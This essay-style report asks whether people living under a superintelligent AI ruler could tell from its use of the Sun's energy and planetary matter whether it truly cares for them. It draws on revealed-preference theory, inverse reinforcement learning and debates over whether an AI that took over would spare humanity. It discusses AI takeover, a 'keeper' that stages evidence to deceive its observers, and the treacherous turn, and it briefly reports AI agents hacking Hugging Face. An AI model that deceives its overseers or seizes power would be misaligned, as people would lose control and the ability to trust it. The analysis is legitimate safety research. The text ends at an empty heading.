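# Whether a superintelligent ruler's use of energy and matter would reveal its real aims

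## What is the question, and how large is the surplus?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every mental task. Much of the writing on such systems concerns whether people could control one, or whether it would kill them. This report considers a less familiar case, in which a superintelligent AI, here called the ruler, holds final power over humanity and nobody can remove it, but people are alive, healthy and comfortable.

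The ruler controls far more energy and matter than any human government has, perhaps most of the Sun's light and the material of several planets. People use a little of this, and the rest is the surplus. Some of what the ruler builds with it may be large enough for people to see with telescopes. The question is whether they could infer what the ruler wants from how it uses the surplus, and in particular whether it genuinely cares about them.

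### Steward and keeper

Two hypotheses about the ruler matter most. One is that it is a steward, which values human wellbeing and freedom for their own sake. The other is that it is a keeper, which maintains humans for some other reason and steers what they believe about that reason. Neither word is an established term. The definition of a steward includes freedom because an animal in a good zoo also has food, medicine and safety. Steering beliefs is part of being a keeper because if a ruler kept people as research subjects and told them so, they would not need to infer its aims.

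*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) offers one reason a superintelligence might keep people much as a farmer keeps livestock. The paper models an AI that is misaligned (its goals are not the ones people would want it to have), acquisitive and stronger than humans, and that chooses between trading with them and robbing them. If people can move to a rival AI, robbery drives them away and lowers the robber's future income. If they have nowhere to go, they can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would make robbery unprofitable. The AI therefore takes only part of what they make, out of self-interest rather than affection. Such an AI might also want to influence what people believe, since they might stop working if they thought of themselves as livestock.

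However, the motive weakens as the ruler grows. A ruler that runs on starlight needs little that eight billion people could make. If it still kept humans, it would have to want something from them that energy cannot easily provide. We can only guess at its reasons. Perhaps it studies them, made a promise to a rival long ago, or hopes to look trustworthy to some other power it may one day meet.

Simple hostility is less of a puzzle. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that a hostile AI would behave well until it was too strong for people to stop. A ruler is already that strong, so if it wanted people gone, it would have little reason to wait. The keeper is the harder case because it still has a use for people, and for their good opinion, after it has won.

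The two hypotheses do not cover every case. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on whether advanced civilisations might lie dormant until the universe is colder, points out that a civilisation might consider its ultimate values only probably right and hedge against being wrong. A ruler with such doubts could preserve humans in case they turn out to matter, so it would not quite be a steward or a keeper.

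### Why the surplus looks like evidence

A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental aim, such as energy or security, is something it wants because it helps with something else. A steward has human wellbeing among its final aims, while a keeper values it only instrumentally, if at all. We can't tell from the ruler's intelligence which of the two it is. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The superintelligent will* for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

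The ruler's words don't help much either, because a steward and a keeper would both say that they care about people, and neither would give up anything by saying it. How the ruler uses the surplus looks more promising as evidence, because a tonne of metal in one machine is not available for another. An agent that always wants more of something has to give up some of it whenever it uses resources for anything else, so its choices ought to bear some relation to its final aims. This argument assumes that the ruler's wants are never fully satisfied. A ruler that already had all it wanted could use the remainder for anything, at no sacrifice.

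Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, a thesis he calls instrumental convergence. If he is right, the fact that a ruler gathers energy reveals little about its final goals, and the evidence has to come from what it does with that energy.

Hardly anyone has written on this question directly, though some works address related ones. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a "Shepherd Test", which examines how an AI treats agents weaker than itself and whether it can reason morally about them. A keeper might pass this test, since it could understand the ethics of unequal power and treat people kindly without caring about them. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* comes closer, since it raises the problem of detecting whether an AI is altruistic or hostile. It proposes that one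 could in principle infer this from the system's full internal structure, but a ruler's subjects are unlikely to have access to that.

In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), the physicist S. Jay Olson supposes that astronomers sight a civilisation spreading across distant galaxies, and calculates what remains for the observers. He finds that almost any plausible detection would limit the observers' own future expansion to some extent. He treats the civilisation as highly driven, takes no position on how it would engineer its galaxies, and does not try to infer its aims from what it builds. An answer about the ruler has to draw on work done for other purposes.

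### Weighing an observation

Bayes' rule states how far an observation should move someone between two hypotheses. One starts with the odds before the observation and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under the other. For an observation E:

P(steward | E) / P(keeper | E) = [P(steward) / P(keeper)] × [P(E | steward) / P(E | keeper)]

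The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. P(E | steward) stands for the probability of seeing E if the ruler is a steward.

An employee rings in sick. From past experience, his manager thinks he is three times as likely to be ill as to be taking a free day, so the odds are 3 to 1. The call does not change the odds, because he would ring in either case, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. At lunchtime a colleague sees him buying bread. He would need bread whether or not he was ill, so the odds are still 3 to 1. Then the colleague sees him collect a prescription. If a sick employee would do this with probability 0.4 and a shirker with probability 0.02 (both figures are illustrative), the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds become 60 to 1, and the manager can be about 98 per cent sure that the man is ill.

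But suppose the employee knew that his colleague would be standing outside the pharmacy. A shirker might then stage the errand, so the chance that a shirker runs it might rise from 0.02 to 0.2. The ratio would fall to 2 and the odds would be only 6 to 1, even though the errand looks the same from across the street.

A ruler's declaration that it loves humanity is like the phone call. The open question is whether anything it builds could serve as the prescription. The answer depends on how much the ruler knows about the people watching, and a superintelligent ruler presumably knows a great deal.

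### The energy budget

The usual idea of how anyone could harness a star's energy output comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson. According to *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020), Dyson suggested in 1960 that exponential growth in a species' energy supply could lead it to surround its star with an artificial biosphere. After readers wrote in, he explained that he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star", not a solid shell, which he thought mechanically impossible. A Dyson swarm is a large number of structures around a star that together capture much of its light.

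Wright gives several reasons why a rigid shell around a star would fail. The simplest is that the star's pulls on the different parts of a perfect sphere cancel exactly, wherever inside the sphere the star sits, so nothing holds the sphere in place. A small push would set it drifting into the star unless its builders kept correcting its position. The members of a swarm avoid this because each follows its own orbit. Dyson argued in 1966 that builders could in principle get enough material for a sphere some metres thick by taking planets apart.

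Dyson held that the infrared glow he wanted astronomers to look for, the waste heat of the swarm, did not depend on how or why anyone had built it. That makes the glow useful in a search for alien technology but little help in working out what the builder wants. Capturing light is unlikely to be anyone's final aim, and the same swarm could serve many different aims. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology beyond Earth, notes speculation that Dyson spheres could be used for communication or as directed-energy weapons, as well as power stations.

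Current energy use is a rough guide to how much of such an output people would need. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so this is roughly 2.3 kilowatts per person, about two-thirds of which is wasted as heat.

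The International Astronomical Union's 2015 Resolution B3 set the Sun's nominal output at 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance, this is 1,361 watts on each square metre facing the Sun. Earth intercepts the light that falls on a disc of its own radius, 6,378 kilometres, so it receives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts.

A very generous ruler might allot every living person 10 megawatts, an invented figure more than four thousand times the present average use per person.

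| | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 megawatts for each of 8.2 billion people | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.83 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The allotment is about one part in five billion of the Sun's output, which equals nearly half the sunlight that reaches Earth. People would have to use most of it away from Earth to avoid overheating the planet.

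The imbalance is smaller for matter than for energy, but still very large. By the IAU values, the Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of Earth, and Jupiter has 318 times. A ruler that left Earth and the Sun untouched would still have all of Jupiter, though most of that is hydrogen and helium.

### Almost everything is surplus

Even a much larger human population would use only a tiny share of the Sun's output. The Census Bureau expects the population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092, and at 10 megawatts per person it would use about three parts in ten billion. A population a thousand times today's would use two parts in ten million at the same rate. For 8.2 billion people to use one per cent of the Sun's output, each would need about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 25 times what all of humanity uses now.

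Growth in human energy use could eliminate the surplus in the long run. The Energy Institute reports that global energy demand has risen six-fold in 75 years. If it kept multiplying by six every 75 years, people would want the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. The surplus is vast because human use is small, so a ruler that let human use grow without limit would eventually have no surplus left. For many centuries, though, nearly all of the Sun's output would remain available to the ruler.

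A small human share of the Sun's output does not by itself count against a ruler, even if it sounds like contempt. Suppose people learn that they receive two parts in ten billion of that output and that the ruler controls the rest. A steward and a keeper would both produce this division if they gave everyone 10 megawatts. The observation is about equally probable under the two hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should stay where they were.

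Refusing people more energy might count against a superintelligent ruler. If it held them to today's 2.3 kilowatts each when they asked for ten times as much, it would save less than one part in a trillion of the Sun's output. A steward could still refuse if it thought the extra power would harm people, but it could not justify the refusal by the amount of energy saved.

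## Can an agent's aims be read from its choices at all?

Economists can see what a shopper buys but not what she wants, so they infer her wants from what she chooses when she could have chosen otherwise. This method is called revealed preference. Computer scientists have developed similar methods for machines and animals. Both fields have worked out quite precisely what an observer must already know to learn anything from choices, and people living under a superintelligent ruler would know much less than that.

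### A shopper with two budgets

The central result on revealed preference is Afriat's theorem (1967), which Krishnamurthy (2025) explains for engineers in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The observer needs the price of every good and the quantity the agent bought on each of several shopping occasions. The theorem assumes that the agent always prefers more of a good to less, so it spends its whole budget. It gives the exact condition under which some utility function, a rule that gives better baskets of goods higher numbers, could explain all the purchases.

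Suppose a shopper has £10 a week for tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and she buys eight packets of tea and one of coffee. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys four of tea and two of coffee. The second basket would have cost only £8 in the first week, so she could have bought it then but chose the first basket instead. She must prefer the first basket. She did not buy it again in the second week because it would have cost £17, which she could not afford.

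Suppose instead that in the first week she had bought two packets of tea and four of coffee, which also costs £10. She could have had the second basket for £8, so she prefers the first to the second. But in the second week the first basket would also have cost £8, so she prefers the second to the first, and no utility function fits both choices.

Afriat's theorem extends this check to any number of occasions. If the choices never run in a circle like this, however long, then some utility function fits them. To find one, the observer looks for a utility φ for each basket and a positive number λ for each occasion, roughly the value of an extra pound, such that for every pair of occasions k and s:

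φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ × (cost of basket s at the prices of occasion k − cost of basket k at those prices)

For the consistent shopper, with both values of λ set to 1, the first basket can be worth anywhere from 2 to 7 more than the second. For the inconsistent shopper, each basket would have to be worth more than the other, which is impossible.

The range from 2 to 7 is also arbitrary, because we could double or cube all the utilities and they would still describe the same choices. Economists call such a utility function ordinal because it gives the order in which she ranks the baskets, not how much more she likes one than another.

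The theorem requires at least two goods. If people could measure only the total energy a ruler uses, they would have a single good, and any utility function that rises with energy would fit. They would need to see how the ruler divides the energy between different uses. Even then, they would learn how it ranks those uses but not why. The shopper could make the same purchases whether she drinks her tea, sells it or gives it to her mother. Likewise, a steward and a keeper could both spend energy on hospitals.

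Krishnamurthy's main application is military radar. A drone manoeuvres, an enemy radar adapts its signals in response, and the drone's operators try to work out what the radar is maximising. This resembles the position of a ruler's subjects more than studying purchases in a shop does, because the radar is an adversary and may deliberately mask its utility function. However, the operators can choose how to provoke the radar, whereas a ruler's subjects cannot control the trade-offs the ruler faces.

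### Choices made by language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran a similar test of consistency on language models. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, then fitted utility functions to the answers. They reported that larger models chose more consistently than smaller ones and that utility functions fitted their choices better.

The experimenters wrote the options, so they knew exactly what the models could choose between. But a model gives up nothing when it picks one sentence over another, so the test is more like a survey than a study of what people buy.

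Observers of present AI systems can sometimes read a system's reasoning as well as watch its choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the researchers who investigated relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned to themselves about how to do it. He adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. A superintelligent ruler's subjects would see only the transcripts it chose to show them.

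### Inverse reinforcement learning

Revealed preference in its basic form treats each purchase as a separate choice, but a ruler's choices come in long sequences, in which an early step may make sense only because of a later one. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, can handle such sequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function that assigns a number to each situation, and the algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. An inverse algorithm starts with the behaviour and a description of how actions lead from one situation to the next, and searches for the reward function that would make that behaviour the best available.

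Several different goals nearly always fit an agent's choices equally well, a problem called unidentifiability. Amin and Singh (2016) separate its causes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and some are trivial. A reward that is the same in every situation fits anything the agent does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change the agent's choices either, much as listing prices in pence instead of pounds doesn't change what people buy.

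Experimental unidentifiability, as Amin and Singh call it, is more serious. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y gives a smaller reward and the agent goes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer can't tell which, because the behaviour would be the same. An observer who can move the walls could put x eleven steps away and y only four. If the agent then settles for y, it must value y as well.

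An observer who is completely free to redesign the environment can remove all the experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh prove that the observer can recover the rewards of d situations, up to the choice of units and with an error of at most ε, in a number of experiments that grows only as the logarithm of d/ε. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of situations. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best one, so ten rounds are enough for about a thousand situations. The observer can find the worst in the same way. For each remaining situation, the observer then offers the agent a choice between that situation for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If it is indifferent at a 30 per cent chance of the best, the situation is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best).

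Inferring an agent's rewards from its choices in a single environment can leave large errors. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. Even the best method that used only one maze misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

No realistic observer could change an agent's environment at will, and people under a superintelligent ruler could hardly change its environment at all. To learn its aims, they would have to wait for something else to change its options, such as a collision that destroyed part of what it had built, and watch what it rebuilt first.

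### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that not knowing the exact reward function does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data would lead to the same result in the intended use. They work out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour the same.

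One such change is potential shaping. It gives the agent a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the action, and s′ is the next situation. Φ is the bonus attached to each situation, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future. Along any route, the bonuses cancel except for the one at the starting point, which all routes share, so the agent ranks the routes as before.

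Another harmless change moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a machine is equally likely to produce A or B. One agent values each at 1, while another values A at 2 and B at 0. Both expect 1 from the machine and prefer a sure 1.5, so watching them make this choice, however often, would not tell them apart. But if someone adjusts the machine to produce A nine times in ten, the second agent expects 1.8 and switches to the machine, while the first still prefers the sure 1.5.

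Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an inference method cannot detect such changes, then wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, the inferred reward can imply almost anything about what the agent will do. This strong result requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as well as on the action and the situation in which the agent takes it.

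People who only wanted to predict a ruler's conduct under unchanged conditions could tolerate much of the ambiguity about its aims. But a keeper is dangerous because conditions may change. For example, it might finish the research for which it keeps people. A long record of kindness before then would fit both a steward and a keeper whose research was still going on.

### When nobody knows how the agent plans

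These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its aims into behaviour, usually that it does so perfectly or with a known kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that converts R into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

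Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because for every reward function there is some planner that would produce the observed behaviour. A man who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be trying to lose and succeeding.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that at every moment it wants to perform exactly the action it performs. A third is that it hates every one of those actions and always chooses what it hates most. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce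 the behaviour, and these add very little to that.

For a sensible explanation of an agent's choices, there is another of about the same length that fits the same choices, in which the agent has the opposite aims and always pursues them in the worst possible way, so simplicity can't tell us which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would give of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's many biases in detail. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language that made the right answer very short. They conclude that inferring someone's aims requires assumptions about what counts as rational or as a plausible goal, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone.

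The mirror-image explanation, that an agent is trying to fail, seems to me a much smaller problem for a superintelligent ruler than for humans. If we assume that the ruler is competent, as is reasonable for an AI that has seized control of a solar system, we can rule out explanations of this kind.

The ruler's competence does not rule out the claim that it simply wants to do whatever it does, because if so, its behaviour is perfect by definition. Competence also does not distinguish a steward from a keeper, since both plan well. To tell them apart, people would have to rely on other assumptions, for example that a ruler's final aims are fairly stable and concern the state of the world more than the ruler's own movements.

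### Inferring preferences from a single state

People might see only what the ruler had already built, and never see it make a decision. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) studies the nearest formal counterpart to this problem. It presents Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), an algorithm for household robots. In its example, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time, and a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle. If Alice did not care about the vase, she would probably have walked through it at some point, so the robot infers that she cares about it.

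The algorithm starts with a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and a guess θ about how much Alice likes or dislikes each of them. It works out how she would behave if the guess were right, on the assumption that she usually picks the better action and does so more reliably when more is at stake. It then considers every way in which she could have acted over the past T steps and ended up with the room as it is now, and adds up the probabilities:

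p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the observed state of the room. Finally, the algorithm adjusts θ to make s₀ more probable, and repeats the process until the probability stops increasing.

This sum is the same kind of quantity as P(E | steward), so anyone who could calculate it for both a steward's aims and a keeper's would have the likelihood ratio.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions omitted something Alice cared about. They compared the RLSP robot with one that only followed its instructions, one that also avoided changing the room's features, and one that avoided making any situation unreachable.

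| Test | Instructions only | Avoids changes | Keeps situations reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | Succeeds | Depends on settings | Depends on settings | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
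| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and went on picking them.

The battery test is closer to the case of a ruler that uses up matter. A toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because it could barely distinguish using a battery to run the train from wanting to get rid of it. The mistake did no harm, since either way the robot should put the other battery in the train. People who saw that a ruler had taken Mercury apart to build something could similarly be unsure whether it wanted the new structure or just wanted to be rid of Mercury.

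The robot broke the distant vase because Alice's shortest route went nowhere near it, so the robot could learn nothing about her from the vase's survival. When Shah and colleagues had the robot treat every starting position for Alice as equally likely, it avoided the vase, because some of her possible routes would have gone through it. Likewise, unless a ruler would otherwise have had some reason to use a moon, leaving it untouched doesn't suggest that the ruler cares about it.

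RLSP's results also depend on how long Alice is assumed to have been acting. If the assumed time is too short, she seems to have had little chance to reveal her preferences, and the robot remains uncertain. If it is too long, two apples in a basket seem few for the time she had, and the robot concludes that she hardly cares about apples. Similarly, a half-finished habitat would suggest that the ruler cares less about finishing it if work began a thousand years ago than if it began last year.

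Alice also values some things that she did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there. The method cannot learn this preference from the state of the world, because human action does not explain why the oxygen is there.

### From grid worlds to simulated robots

The original algorithm worked through all possible pasts, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended it to simulated robots with continuous movements. They trained neural networks to guess which action had led to a given state and what the previous state had been. The algorithm uses these networks to simulate backwards from the observed state to a possible starting point, then simulates forwards using its current estimate of the agent's aims. It adjusts the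 estimate until the two simulations match.

The results were mixed. Given ten snapshots of a simulated "half-cheetah" that another program had trained to run forwards, the algorithm learned behaviour that scored about 6,900 on average, compared with 13,200 for the original runner. A cruder method that rewarded states resembling the snapshots scored about 6,200. When the cheetah ran backwards, the cruder method scored 12,800 and the algorithm 7,900. On a pole-balancing task, the algorithm scored about 335 out of 1,000, while a standard imitation method that was also given the actions scored 1,000.

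The full algorithm did better than the cruder methods on more unusual movements. From one snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell. The cruder methods produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and the algorithm needed fifty snapshots to match the jump fairly closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing snapshot contains more information because the joints are moving slowly, so the cheetah is unlikely to be in the middle of a flip. A snapshot of the cheetah in the air could come from many different jumps. For the same reason, a structure that a ruler is still moving or rebuilding would probably reveal less about its purpose than one the ruler had kept in the same form for centuries.

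### What people would not know about a ruler

The algorithms for inferring aims from a single state had a great advantage over people under a ruler, because they had a model of what each action would do. In the grid worlds this model was exact, and for the simulated robots it was the simulator itself. Shah and colleagues note that without such a model, it is hard to tell whether a person created some feature of the world or found it there.

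People would know some of the physical laws that constrain a ruler but not its technology, which is like seeing a shopper's baskets without the prices. If an observer wrongly assumed that tea and coffee both cost £1.67 a packet in each week, the shopper's two contradictory baskets would both cost about £10. The observer would conclude that she was indifferent between them, and the contradiction would disappear. An observer who is free to guess both the prices and the budgets can make any pattern of spending look consistent.

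People might also be wrong about the ruler's options. If it leaves the outer planets alone, those who think it could easily move them will infer that it likes them where they are, although it may have no way to move them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies mistakes about what an agent could have chosen, and finds that some kinds neither help nor harm the inference on average. Other kinds can be disastrous, according to Skalse and Abate's overview of this research, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They also describe experiments in which wrong models of how people behave led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

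The ruler's choices also depend on its beliefs. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down on a busy road. The drone may have a friendly goal but a map that mislabels the road as the customer's address. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to revealed preference more generally on these grounds, arguing that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes.

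Suppose a ruler spends one unit of energy on a shield that would save humanity from some danger in space. If it weighs costs against expected benefits, and protecting people is the shield's only use, this shows that

p × V ≥ 1

where p is the probability that the ruler gives to the danger and V is the value it places on saving people, in units of energy. If the ruler thinks the danger has a probability of one half, V could be as low as 2. If it thinks the probability is one in a thousand, V must be at least 1,000. (These numbers are illustrative.) The same shield could therefore express great concern or very little.

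Assuming that a superintelligence has accurate beliefs helps only slightly. People would still need to know how likely the danger was, and the ruler might be their only source of information about it.

In one respect the ruler is easier to study than a human society. Lindner and colleagues warn that their method treats the world as the work of a single agent, when in reality many people shape it and get in each other's way. A ruler with final power is closer to that single agent.

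People mainly need to tell a steward from a keeper, which is a more modest task than recovering the ruler's full reward function. They could average over their guesses about the ruler's technology and beliefs, much as Shah and colleagues averaged over Alice's possible starting positions. If a structure would be much more likely under a steward than under a keeper on every reasonable guess, people could treat it as evidence of a steward without knowing how the ruler had built it. If the guesses disagreed about which was more likely to build it, averaging would tend to bring the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

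## What does it show if humans are kept alive and well supplied?

Before they look at anything a superintelligent ruler builds, the people living under it know that it has not killed them. Several writers on AI risk have argued about whether a superintelligence would spare humanity. They wanted to predict what it would do, but their arguments also suggest what people could conclude if it did spare them.

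### The price of sunlight

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because there is so much energy and matter elsewhere in the solar system. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm but left a gap for Earth would give up that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that does not give him a reason to hand it over. Likewise, Yudkowsky argued, an AI with no interest in humans would take the last of the sunlight because it could do slightly more with the extra energy.

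If Yudkowsky is right, a ruler that leaves Earth its sunlight must have some reason to pay for it. Suppose every watt is equally useful to the ruler, and let V be the value it places on keeping Earth lit, as a fraction of the value of the Sun's whole output. Then

V ≥ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is a very low bound. Someone who buys a painting for $77 might have been willing to pay a million dollars for it, or might have refused to pay $78.

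The argument also assumes that the ruler always wants more energy. If it were content with a few gigawatts, it could leave Earth alone without caring about anyone there. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely, partly because companies would regard such an unambitious AI as a failure and build another. He also expects an AI with many wants to have at least one that more energy would always help satisfy. If he is wrong, people's survival is even weaker evidence of what the ruler wants.

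Human survival is good evidence against a ruler that is greedy for energy and indifferent to humans. It does not distinguish a steward from a keeper, because both keep people alive by definition, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

How the ruler keeps people alive might reveal a little more. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. That is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A ruler that needed only living bodies could house them indoors and use the rest of the light, so a sunlit planet is evidence against that kind of ruler, but not against one that wants to study people in their natural surroundings.

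### The cost of waiting

If keeping people alive delays a ruler that plans to spread to other galaxies, it will also reach fewer of them, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI might need this time, for example, to move people into shelters before its industry boiled the oceans.

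Such a delay would probably lose AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving Earth as well would take more, though Greenblatt thinks this too would probably be less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds running on computers, might take about a trillionth.

Once the ruler has accepted the delay, it gives up almost nothing more by being generous. In the discussion below his post, Greenblatt remarks that a patient AI would lose a negligible amount by giving humans an entire star after a few decades, compared with what it loses from the initial delay. People would probably feel loved if they were given a star, but the gift would be weak evidence of love, since almost any reason for keeping them alive would be strong enough to justify it too.

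These estimates also suggest that a ruler that keeps people alive on a preserved Earth wants more than a record of their minds to study or sell, since uploads would take fewer resources. However, the saving might be too small to matter. In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt estimated that keeping people in their bodies would take anywhere from about the same resources as uploading them to a thousand times as much.

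### How little the ruler needs to care

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity. It could burn living things for fuel, and if it enclosed the Sun or took it apart, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI would gain very little by killing people, between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against their survival would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that most societies would spend far more than that on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He sees no way to be confident that an AI would care less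 than this about the civilisation that made it. Another participant added that guarding people would also take few resources, since several superintelligent police officers for each person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body.

Soares answered that his post was about an AI that did not care at all, and that he had not thought much about other possibilities. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of them. He compared this to people who set out to preserve the environment and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. In the post, he claims that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

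If people found themselves alive and unaltered, Soares's prediction would have failed in their case. This would tell them slightly more than survival alone, because it would be some evidence against the ruler merely liking things that resemble humans. But Christiano argues that a preference worth a billionth of the ruler's resources is enough to save them. If he is right, their survival shows only that the ruler has a preference of about that size, which need not involve any affection.

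### Trade and fear

A ruler might spare people to stay on good terms with other powerful beings. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), a draft paper, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have preferences that dominate on the largest scale. They could be old civilisations, other superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or a god. If these beings have norms, a newcomer would have a reason to follow them, because its own fortunes might depend on doing so. Bostrom is mainly advising humans about the AI they build, but a selfish ruler could reason in the same way.

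Sparing humans might let the ruler show, using few resources, that it does not turn on those who have helped it. If it later met another superintelligence, that superintelligence could consider how it had treated its makers. The ruler might also keep humans alive because it expects someone to pay for them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

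Some of these bargains would not require the parties to meet. In what decision theorists call acausal trade, each party does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. Soares says a related argument for cooperating with distant civilisations has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it.

Turchin (2021) argues in *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter addressed mainly to an unfriendly AI, that exterminating humanity is not in the AI's interest for several instrumental reasons. If the letter convinced a ruler, people would be safe, but they would have no more reason than before to think the ruler cared about them.

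Asked how much of his hope for slight care rested on trade and how much on intrinsic kindness, Greenblatt guessed 60 per cent trade and 40 per cent kindness, but said he did not know. One reader of his post was more pessimistic. He put the chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it acquired in training at about 1 per cent, the chance that it would do so through acausal trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse at 1 per cent, and the chance that it would do so because of aliens at 5 to 10 per cent. If we treat these as separate possibilities, the AI's own preferences would explain only 8 to 14 per cent of the cases where people survived.

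Both estimates concern AIs that seize power against their developers' intentions, so they don't cover a ruler that people deliberately and successfully made a steward. Someone who thinks such success is likely could be more hopeful. The reader also doubted that many aliens would offer anything in exchange for keeping humans alive, because they would have to care about losing humans in particular, even if a trillion happy beings lived somewhere else.

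### The possibility of a simulation

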